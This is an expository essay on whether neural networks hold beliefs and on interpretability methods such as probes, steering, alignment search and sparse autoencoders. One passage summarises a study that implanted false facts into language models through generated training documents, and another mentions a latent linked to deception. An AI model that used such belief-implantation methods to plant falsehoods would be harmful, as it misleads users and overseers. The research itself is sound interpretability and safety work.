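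Another proposal identifies a stored belief with a disposition, just as sugar is soluble even when no water is nearby. Believing that dogs have fur would mean having a network that enters a certain hidden pattern when it receives that proposition. Dispositions last, as beliefs do. But Ramsey and colleagues object that Clouseau's network would have the dispositions for the hotel and the train at the same time, and the proposal doesn't explain how one could contribute to an inference while the other did not. This objection seems right as far as it goes. A disposition describes what would happen with some other input, so a further account has to explain how the network uses the disposition now.

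### Several active beliefs in one pattern

Other replies concern beliefs that a person is using at the moment. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and critics suggested that this pattern is the belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues objected that a person can hold a belief for years, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas a pattern of activation lasts only as long as the input. They also objected that people have a great many beliefs at once, but a network has only one pattern at a time.

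The first reason rules out activation patterns as stored beliefs, but the second doesn't rule out several beliefs being active at once, because a single total pattern can carry more than one representation, as it does in the chimpanzee-and-onion network. Egan suggests that the weights and the learning history explain standing beliefs, while the current pattern explains the beliefs involved in a particular act. She adds that classical theories need a similar division, because they can't store a separate sentence for everything a person believes.

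Clark's *Dealing in Futures* makes a related suggestion about regions of state space. If a network has a distinct region for the fact that a mouse is eating sesame seeds, Clark finds it unclear in what sense the network lacks an inner item corresponding to that belief. Patterns from different occasions can then count as the same belief if they fall in the same region, much as with Shea's clusters.

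A two-unit network can make the distinctions that Clouseau's case requires. Let the vector a = (1, 2) represent that the train no longer runs, and b = (2, 1) that the hotel is closed. If both beliefs are active, the state is v = (3, 3). Three later units read this state:

train = (2u₂ − u₁) / 3
hotel = (2u₁ − u₂) / 3
lying = (u₁ + u₂) / 3

Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying if the third value exceeds 0.5. The first two determine which reasons he gives when asked. With only the train belief active, the values are 1, 0 and 1. With only the hotel belief, they are 0, 1 and 1, and with both they are 1, 1 and 2. He reaches the same conclusion each time, but the network has a definite state for each of the three ways he could have reached it, even though both beliefs use both units.

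According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark proposed a counterfactual test for whether a belief caused an act. The belief caused the act if the person wouldn't have performed the act without it. This test doesn't require the belief to be a discrete inner state. For example, someone who sees a car crash and calls for help wouldn't have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur, so only the first belief passes the test.

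Stich objects that the test fails when another cause could have produced the same effect. Suppose Clouseau used only the train belief. Without it, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so the test wrongly implies that the train belief had no effect.

One possible repair, based on the network, is to remove a belief while preventing anything new from becoming active. If only the train belief is active, the state is (1, 2). Removing that belief leaves (0, 0), and the conclusion disappears because the hotel belief cannot become active later and take its place. If both beliefs are active from the start, removing either one leaves the conclusion in place because the other is enough to produce it. Yet this is the case in which we would ordinarily say that both played a part.

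The repair works only if beliefs become active before they have effects. Ramsey and colleagues' networks don't meet this condition, because they go straight from a question to an answer without activating any of the other propositions they store. Ramsey and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for stored knowledge that shapes an answer without becoming active. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* mentions the related objection that feedforward networks are too weak to model even short-term memory, so a mind may have what they lack.

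### What folk psychology commits us to

Even if the brain had no discrete state for each belief, the conclusion would follow only if folk psychology required one. Clark thinks it doesn't, because saying that Pepa believes the sun will shine describes what she is ready to do and say, and many inner systems may contribute to that. He notes that brain damage can break up abilities that common sense treats as single, such as recognising everyday objects, and argues that such discoveries don't show that people lack the knowledge in question. Egan agrees that folk psychology leaves open how beliefs are built, but insists that they are inner causes of behaviour.

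Stich also came to doubt the last step of the argument. Showing that folk psychology is wrong about beliefs doesn't show that there are none. Ancient astronomers were wrong about the planets, which exist, and chemists were wrong about phlogiston, which doesn't. The 1990 paper had treated telling these cases apart as a matter of judgement. Stich now thought that no correct theory of reference would settle such cases, so the claim that beliefs don't exist may be neither true nor false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Ramsey moved in the opposite direction, arguing in 2007 that networks of this sort contain no inner representations.

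### Are the parts of a thought really there?

In *Belief and cognitive architecture*, Ramsey notes that the dispute over beliefs became tied to a dispute over how the mind computes. Jerry Fodor defended beliefs using the classical theory, which holds that thinking consists of manipulating sentence-like symbols. Ramsey and Stich used connectionism to argue against beliefs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, based their case for the classical theory on what they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and anyone who can infer P from "P and (Q and R)" can also infer it from "P and Q". The classical theory explains this by holding that thoughts have parts. If one symbol stands for John, one for loving and one for Mary, the mind can rearrange the symbols and apply the same operations to them. Fodor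 and Pylyshyn argued that a network could explain systematicity only by implementing a classical system.

Smolensky proposed tensor products, which bind fillers to roles in one vector, as a solution. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, the central claim behind such models is that a network can have a combinatorial syntax, and processes sensitive to it, without being classical.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a tensor product doesn't contain its parts the way a sentence contains its words. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" has written "John", but a network in the state (3, −1, 2, 1), the vector for a red square beside a blue circle, is not also in the state (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6), the vector for the red square alone. On their view, only the activations a network actually has can cause anything, so the parts can't explain how it thinks.

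Van Gelder, also in 1990, distinguished two ways for a representation to have parts. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. Functional compositionality requires only reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and getting the parts back. For example, let 1 stand for John and 3 for Mary, and encode "x loves y" as 2ˣ × 3ʸ. "John loves Mary" is then 2¹ × 3³ = 54, and "Mary loves John" is 2³ × 3¹ = 24. The numerals 1 and 3 don't appear in 54 or 24, but factorising either number recovers both people and their roles.

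The parts of a representation can be recoverable without being used, and Fodor and McLaughlin could say that 54 has no effects that depend on the 1. But a network can respond to parts without first extracting them. In 1990 David Chalmers trained a network to turn the vector for an active sentence, such as "John loves Michael", directly into the vector for its passive form. The network also worked for sentences outside its training set, though no step recovered the separate words.

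In 1995, Smolensky granted that the network's algorithm operates on individual activations and weights, not on the parts of a tensor product. He maintained that these parts are still indispensable for explaining what the network does. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, summarises this position as the view that vectors encode classical trees, and rejects it.

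Smolensky may have conceded too much. By Fodor and McLaughlin's test, the chimpanzee pattern is present in the first chimpanzee-and-onion network and absent from the rotated one, although the two behave identically. If the pattern has an effect in the first network, it is hard to see why it would not have the same effect in the second.

Systematicity is a separate problem, and the objection to connectionism is stronger here. If a network finds the lover in a sentence by taking an inner product with a fixed role vector, the same calculation works whether the lover is John or Mary. But a network can also learn to represent "John loves Mary" without being able to represent "Mary loves John", so being a network doesn't guarantee systematicity. Critics of Fodor and McLaughlin, including Aizawa, answered that a classical architecture doesn't guarantee it either, since a program can have rules for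 one sentence and not for the other. Chalmers argued that if the argument worked against all networks, it would also apply to the brain. To explain systematicity, both theories need further assumptions about how the mind processes its symbols or vectors.

Robert Hadley proposed a tougher test, in which a network must understand "Mary loves John" even though "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in its training. Niklasson and van Gelder claimed success on this test in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), but Hadley considered their result borderline at best. They also remarked that no leading defender of the classical theory had conceded in print that any network met the challenge. McLaughlin (2009) still held that thought is systematic and that connectionists had to explain why.

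### One vector with many divisions

Both disputes assume that we know what the parts of a vector are. Clouseau's state v = (3, 3) is the sum of the train vector a = (1, 2) and the hotel vector b = (2, 1). It is also the sum of c = (3, 0) and d = (0, 3). Since v is the sum of x and v − x for any vector x, it can be divided in infinitely many ways. If all of these parts were causes, it would mean very little to say that a is a cause.

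Forces in physics raise a similar problem. If two people pull a cart with ropes, one north and one east, it moves north-east. We could divide the total force in countless other ways, but the division into north and east is special because either person can let go of their rope. The parts of a network's state may also have separate sources. If one earlier layer added a and another added b, we can say where each came from. But their origin alone doesn't give a and b separate effects later on, because layers that had added c and d would have left exactly the same state.

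What the rest of the network does with the state is more informative. The table shows what happens to Clouseau's reasons if we remove each part from v. The last two columns are for a different network, whose later units simply read u₁/3 and u₂/3:

| Part removed | State left | Train | Hotel | u₁/3 | u₂/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
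| b | (1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| c | (0, 3) | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | (3, 0) | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In Clouseau's network, removing a eliminates one reason and leaves the other unchanged, while removing c disturbs both. The reverse is true in the other network, although the state is the same. a and b are the parts of v in Clouseau's network because later processing can respond to either without the other. The unit for "lying" alone couldn't establish this, since it responds only to the total of u₁ and u₂ and gives the same result whichever of the four parts we remove.

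Fodor and McLaughlin's test gives the wrong result here. It favours c and d because a network in state (3, 3) has two units at 3, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) appear nowhere in it. But nothing in Clouseau's network uses c and d separately.

Defining parts by their use has some awkward consequences. A network with all four of the later units in the table would have two real divisions of the same state, so there would be no single correct division. If the network had only the train unit, that unit would determine how strongly the state represents the train but not which vector to subtract, because a, a + b and a + 2b all change its value by 1. The choice of a depends on what else the network reads. When two combinations of features produce the same vector, as in the pentagon, no later unit can respond differently to them.

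Researchers usually decide which content to look for before they know which division the network uses. Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue that neuroscientists can't identify the vehicles of representation without first assigning contents to them. *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* agrees that an experimenter has to start with some variable, such as a feature of a stimulus or an aspect of behaviour. This affects how we search for a representation, but choosing a variable doesn't make the network use it. An experimenter who chose c and d in Clouseau's network would find that neither matched a single reason.

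### What would show that a model holds a belief

Chalmers returned to these issues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. His main challenge for the field is to build a "thought logging" system that records all of an AI system's relevant attitudes as they change.

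A thought log has to record not only which concepts are active, but also how they are bound together and the model's attitude to the resulting proposition. If "chimpanzee", "onion" and "liking" are all active, the model might represent that chimpanzees like onions, represent it as an open question, or represent the three concepts without combining them. The log also has to distinguish active beliefs from stored ones, since a model that stores millions of facts uses very few of them in any one answer.

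In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for counting an internal representation as belief-like. It should be accurate on the whole and coherent, so that the model doesn't treat both a claim and its denial as probably true. It should be uniform, meaning that one way of reading it works across many subjects, and the model should use it to produce its answers. The use condition separates a and b from c and d. Uniformity limits how freely we can choose a new division for every topic, because unlimited choice would make beliefs easy to find in almost any network.

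Stewart Slocum and colleagues came close to repeating the step from Network A to Network B in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They implanted false facts in language models, then tested whether a model applied the new fact to questions several steps removed from it, whether it kept asserting the fact when challenged, and whether the fact resembled genuine knowledge when measured with a probe of the model's activations. Models trained on many generated documents that took the fact for granted often passed all three tests, but models whose weights were edited directly did not. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle even after training.

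These results weaken the claim that distributed storage can't gain beliefs one at a time. They also support Egan's qualification of that claim, since a person who forgets having unplugged the phone also loses several related beliefs. Similarly, an implanted fact that changed nothing else would hardly count as a belief. The results don't establish which belief produced any particular answer. Clouseau's case requires an intervention on the active state that removes only the candidate belief.

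## Finding representations in trained networks

Clouseau's two beliefs were easy to separate because we chose their vectors ourselves. Nobody chooses the vectors in a trained language model, so researchers have to estimate them from its activations. The results may show that a decoder can read some property from the state, that the network uses the property, or that the network itself divides its state in the way the method proposes. Shi and colleagues sort such claims more finely, into six levels:

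| Level | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the property better than one that ignores the activations |
| Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder reads the property to within a stated error |
| Identification | The method recovers the feature directions themselves |
| Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations |
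| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the proposed route |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to |

A result can hold at one level and fail at an earlier one. For example, if we replace Clouseau's state (3, 3) with the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 3), the substitution succeeds because his behavior doesn't change, but his network doesn't use those two vectors.

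### Probes and the Othello model

A probe is a decoder that researchers train on labelled examples. To test for a representation of French, they might record a model's activations on French and English texts, fit a weighted sum of those activations that separates the two groups, and check it on new texts.

The best-known case involves Othello, a board game in which each player places discs and flips any of the opponent's discs trapped between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. Nonlinear probes could still read the contents of the squares from its activations. Linear probes did badly, which suggested that the model encoded the board nonlinearly.

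Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the choice of labels. Instead of training probes to distinguish black discs from white ones, they trained them to distinguish the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). Accuracy varied by layer:

| Probe | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
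|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |
| Linear, on an untrained network | 33.9% | 37.0% |

Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. No weighted sum of m and t can separate black from white, just as no set of letter weights could accept "wig" and "leg" but reject "weg" and "lig". A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t itself, so its 98.7% accuracy doesn't show that the model ever computes which discs are black.

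The linear probe's 75% accuracy is even weaker evidence than it looks. Averaged over a game, a little under half of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the discs at random would be right about 73% of the time.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", and finds that a linear probe works even on a one-layer model. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use the Othello case to argue that claims about linear representation are well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and set of test data. The test data can matter as much as the feature. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

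### Readable but unused

A probe may succeed because of something in the input, with little help from what the network learned. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) in which probes on a chess model with random weights scored 0.89 out of 1 at predicting whether a player could still castle. Castling rights correlate with the move number and with how the moves are written down, so a probe can predict them without any representation of the board. The Othello probes did badly on an untrained network, which suggests that their success on the trained network depended on what it had learned.

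Training can also produce a property that contributes little to the network's performance. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found individual units in language models that detect French text. Switching off one such unit raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. How well a unit detects something therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much it affects the model's predictions.

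To test whether the Othello model used its representation of the board, Nanda and colleagues edited that representation. They added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine" on one square to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's most probable moves, and counted the moves wrongly included or left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Removing a disc by adding the direction for "empty" reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

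This is strong evidence that the model uses the board to predict moves, but it may also use other methods. From about the middle of the game, the model often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict the moves. Changing the board still changed the predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one method.

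Adding a direction to change a model's behaviour is called steering. A successful attempt shows that the direction affects the network, but not that it is one of the network's own parts. Suppose only Clouseau's train belief is active, so his state is (1, 2). Adding (3, 0) gives (4, 2), and his later units then read

train = (2 × 2 − 4) / 3 = 0
hotel = (2 × 4 − 2) / 3 = 2

He now gives the hotel as his reason and no longer mentions the train. The hotel vector is (2, 1), and (3, 0) is twice the hotel vector minus the train vector, but an experimenter could easily mistake (3, 0) for the direction of the hotel belief. Steering has to be selective as well as effective, so a good experiment also checks whether anything changed that should have stayed the same.

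### Swapping part of a state

Distributed alignment search makes this kind of check systematic. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher first writes down an algorithm the network might be using, then looks for a subspace of the network's activations that corresponds to one of the algorithm's variables.

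Suppose a network receives four symbols and must output "yes" if the first pair and the second pair both match, or if neither does. One possible algorithm computes P, which is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, and Q, which does the same for the second pair. It then outputs "yes" if P and Q are equal. For the input AABB, both are 1, and for ABCD, both are 0, so the output is "yes" in each case. But if we run the algorithm on AABB and replace P with its value from ABCD, then P = 0 and Q = 1, and the output changes to "no".

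If the network uses this algorithm, the corresponding swap in its activations should have the same effect. Suppose it has two units and encodes P along (0.8, 0.6) and Q along (−0.6, 0.8). Its state is (0.2, 1.4) for AABB and (0, 0) for ABCD. The swap has three steps:

1. Rotate both states so that the first coordinate gives P and the second gives Q. They become (1, 1) and (0, 0).
2. Replace the first coordinate of the AABB state with the one from ABCD, which gives (0, 1).
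3. Rotate the result back, which gives (−0.6, 0.8), and let the rest of the network continue from there.

Swapping unit 1 alone would give the state (0, 1.4), in which P is still 0.84 and Q has risen to 1.12. The method therefore needs the right rotation. It learns this by gradient descent, making the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. The proportion of answers that match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

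This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because the swap changes one variable and should leave the other unchanged. The network answers "yes" to both original inputs, so it can't produce the correct "no" by repeating either answer.

Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments in small networks for equality and for entailment between words. The representation of equality did not break down into representations of the things being compared, but the representation of entailment consisted of representations of the individual words, so even a perfect alignment may not identify the network's smallest parts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a language model, and made the method learn the size of the subspace, which researchers previously had to find by trial and error.

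### When the map is too flexible

A rotation is a fairly simple map for aligning a network with an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs produce different activation vectors and that the later layers can produce every possible output.

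A flexible enough map can work as a lookup table, assigning each activation vector the values that the algorithm would have for the input that produced it. After a swap, the map can turn the new values into some activation vector that happens to produce the required answer. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network may have learned nothing like it.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Their flexible maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models that were too small to do the task.

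The problem doesn't arise with linear maps, so the objection has little force against the original form of distributed alignment search, which uses them. But some features seem to have nonlinear representations, which a linear map could miss. More flexible maps would help to find those features, though there is no principled limit on how flexible the maps should be. Horgan and Tienson's account faced a similar threat, since anyone free to relabel a network's states could make its behaviour fit almost any sequence of thoughts.

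As the language models learned, simpler maps became enough for a perfect alignment, so it is useful to report how complex a map had to be and whether an equally complex map also works on an untrained network.

### How a sparse autoencoder divides a state

Probes and alignment searches test for properties a researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, from unlabelled activations. It has many more hidden units than the activation vector has entries, and training penalises it for using many of them at once. Researchers often call these hidden units features, but "latents" is safer because it is an open question whether they match the network's features.

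For an activation vector x, the autoencoder works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a strength for each latent, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ), where eᵢ is a list of learned weights and bᵢ is a learned bias.
2. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds the results to a constant vector c. The sum, x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, is the reconstruction.
3. Training adjusts all of these values to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many activation vectors:

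loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first part is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, where |dᵢ| is the length of a direction and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

Suppose the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and the state is (1.2, 1.6). We could rebuild the state exactly as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.28 with the first two directions and 0.2 with the third, so the autoencoder should use the third alone. Reducing its strength from 2 to 1.95 lowers the loss slightly further, to 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975. The penalty therefore makes latents a little too weak even when their directions are right.

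A vector can be split into a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, and the autoencoder picks one by balancing reconstruction accuracy against the total strength of the active latents. This finds the split the network itself uses only if the network combines a few features at a time from a large set. The loss doesn't measure whether later layers use the directions separately.

### From Claude 3 Sonnet to attribution graphs

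*Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, made this method famous. It appeared in May 2024 and again as a preprint in 2026. Anthropic's researchers trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the latents were "dead", meaning they stayed inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

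Many of the others were easy to interpret. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, deception or errors in code. Fixing some of these latents at high values changed the model's output in the expected way. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into a latent for deception, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. They also chose which examples to show and tuned the strength of the steering by hand, so the work showed that the method can succeed, but not how often it does.

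Shi and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers later trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, with only 7% of the latents dead. Google trained and released more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, using over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Researchers also moved from reconstructing activations to imitating computations. For example, a transcoder learns to produce an MLP's output from its input using a small number of active latents.

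Attribution graphs use such imitations to trace how latents affect one another on a particular prompt. An error term makes up the difference wherever the imitation is inaccurate. In one 18-layer model, 39% of the influence in the graphs, weighted by its strength, passed through these error terms. Anthropic researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

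### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

An autoencoder's latents often split into narrower ones when its dictionary is larger. If the latents were the network's own units, a larger dictionary should instead add missing units and leave the existing ones unchanged. Splitting might reveal finer distinctions that the network makes, but it can also happen when there are none. Makelov and colleagues (2025) showed that, for artificial data with only two underlying features, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents could achieve a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

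A more troublesome failure is absorption, in which a latent for a general property stays inactive in some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along w₁ and the word "short" along w₂, two perpendicular directions of length 1. On the word "short", the state is w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with one latent for each direction uses both to rebuild this state, with a penalty of 2λ. But if the second latent points along w₁ + w₂ instead, it can rebuild the state by itself, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ because w₁ + w₂ has a length of about 1.41. The loss therefore favours a latent for "starts with S" that stays inactive on "short".

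Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Google's Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected most words beginning with S but not "short", which activated its own latent instead. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, whereas removing any other latent had little effect. Someone who inspected only the texts that activated the S latent would miss the absorption, because it occurs in texts where that latent is inactive.

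Different random starting weights can also lead to different dictionaries, and how much they differ depends on the training method. In one comparison of two small dictionaries for GPT-2, 94% of the latents in the first had a close match in the second. But autoencoders trained only to preserve the model's output learned different latents from different starts. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappear from run to run carry most of the useful information. The other latents tended to lie in subspaces that did reappear, as if each run had drawn different axes in the same plane.

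If the plane is stable across runs but the latents in it are not, we have no more reason to treat a latent from one run as the network's own unit than a latent from another. A direction that is stable across runs may not be the network's own unit either, because a bias in the loss could produce the same absorbed latent every time.

### Dictionaries that stay close to random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much the usual tests depend on what an autoencoder has learned. They trained some autoencoders normally. In others, they gave every latent a random direction and allowed it to move only a limited way, so that its cosine similarity with its starting direction never fell below 0.8. The restricted autoencoders did almost as well:

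| Test | Normal training | Directions kept near their random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting when a latent is active from a description of it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. But latents kept "near their random start" could still move a long way towards real features. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The encoders were trained without this restriction.

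When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Detection with one latent got only slightly worse. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction was therefore a poor guide to whether an autoencoder had found the right directions. The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents, recovered 43% of the features, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common.

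### Replies and remaining uses

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of autoencoders. More demanding tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. For example, when Makelov and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of changing a name in a sentence by editing only a few latents, dictionaries with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones.

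The chess study provides further evidence, because researchers know exactly which pieces are on the board. When Karvonen and colleagues used the autoencoders' latents to rebuild the board, the best autoencoders scored 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for autoencoders trained on a network with random weights. The autoencoders had clearly picked up something the chess model learned. Linear probes scored 0.98, though, so the autoencoders missed some of the information about the board.

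The failures also aren't evidence against superposition. The example of absorption involved two features at right angles, so the loss can produce the wrong latents even when features don't interfere. Some designs reduce the problem. Matryoshka autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the activations from the first few latents alone, from a larger group, and so on, which discourages specialised latents from firing in place of general ones. In one comparison on Gemma-2-2B, this cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05.

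A set of latents can be useful even if it doesn't match how the network divides its state. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They looked through the latents that influenced the classifier and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off the same number of random latents made no difference. They still had to recognise which latents concerned gender, but they didn't need examples in which gender didn't predict profession.

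In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues divided a network's weights instead of its activations, splitting about 28 million parameters of a small language model into 38,912 simple pieces. When they halved, doubled or quadrupled the number of pieces available, the number the method used stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active latents in comparable transcoders grew with the size of the dictionary. We would expect a stable count if the pieces belonged to the network, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal drastically changed the output.

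### How the methods compare

If researchers already know which concept they want to detect, simpler methods usually do better than autoencoders. Shi and colleagues report a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues that covered 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Linear probes and the difference in means were among the best detectors. The difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders would help when labelled examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data. On average, autoencoders did worse than an ordinary probe in all four conditions.

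Wu and colleagues also compared ways of making a model bring up a concept. Their score runs from 0 to 2 and combines whether the concept appears, whether the model still follows its instructions and whether the text is fluent:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| A small trained change to the model's representations | 0.543 |
| Adding the difference in means | 0.239 |
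| Steering with an autoencoder latent | 0.165 |

Stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions. Autoencoders scored low partly because the benchmark relied on automatic labels to choose their latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to help choose them, the results came close to those of LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model with little compute, though prompting still did better.

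Choosing between autoencoders is harder because the benchmarks are unreliable. SAEBench (2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders, and Matryoshka designs led on five of eight measures. In 2026, Chanin audited six of SAEBench's tests. On one of them, a dictionary with the correct directions and exactly the right strengths ranked below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders, so that test can't show which method is closest to correct.

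### Describing activations in words

A direction is only useful to a person who can tell what it means. Researchers usually give a language model the texts that most strongly activate a latent and ask it to describe the latent. To test the description, a second model uses it to predict which new texts will activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues' restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on this test.

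People find patterns so easily that a plausible description of a unit is weak evidence of what it represents. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of the sentences that most strongly activated certain units of the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

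Knowing when a latent is active also reveals little about what it does. Anthropic researchers tested this in May 2026 with groups of three to five latents that responded to similar texts. A language model had to pick the one that would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, the model scored 0.457 from the texts alone. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also had the words each latent promoted and the later latents each one affected.

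Newer methods feed activations into a language model. Barez and colleagues describe Patchscopes, which uses the model's own abilities to explain its intermediate states, and LatentQA, which fine-tunes a model to describe activations in words. These methods can answer questions that nobody has trained a probe for. But a fluent answer might come from facts the explaining model learned in training, or from a guess about the surrounding text, so it needs the same checks as a probe. For example, if the explanation is that the state represents Paris, changing the part of the state responsible should change the model's later behavior.

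Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in activation space that most increases the model's probability of producing that word, now or later, averaged over many texts. This let the researchers describe part of an activation as a weighted list of a few words. For a range of concepts, this part typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance in the concept's vector. They asked the model to name members of a category and replaced this part with the corresponding part for another concept. The new concept was then among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials. When they replaced the rest of the vector instead, this happened in 5% of trials.

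A sparse autoencoder could lose all of that small part and still explain more than 90% of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues found that few autoencoder directions align with it, but they did not test whether autoencoders' reconstructions preserve it.

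## Representations that form curves and surfaces

A linear probe, a difference in means and a latent in a sparse autoencoder each pick out one direction in activation space. These methods suit a network that encodes each feature along a direction, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes. Since 2024, researchers have found features that fit this hypothesis badly, such as days of the week that lie on a circle, numbers that lie on a spiral, and positions in a list that differ only in the size of a vector. A curve takes up more dimensions than a line, and two points on a curve don't combine the way two separate directions do, so these features affect how many representations one state can carry.

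### From word analogies to a hypothesis

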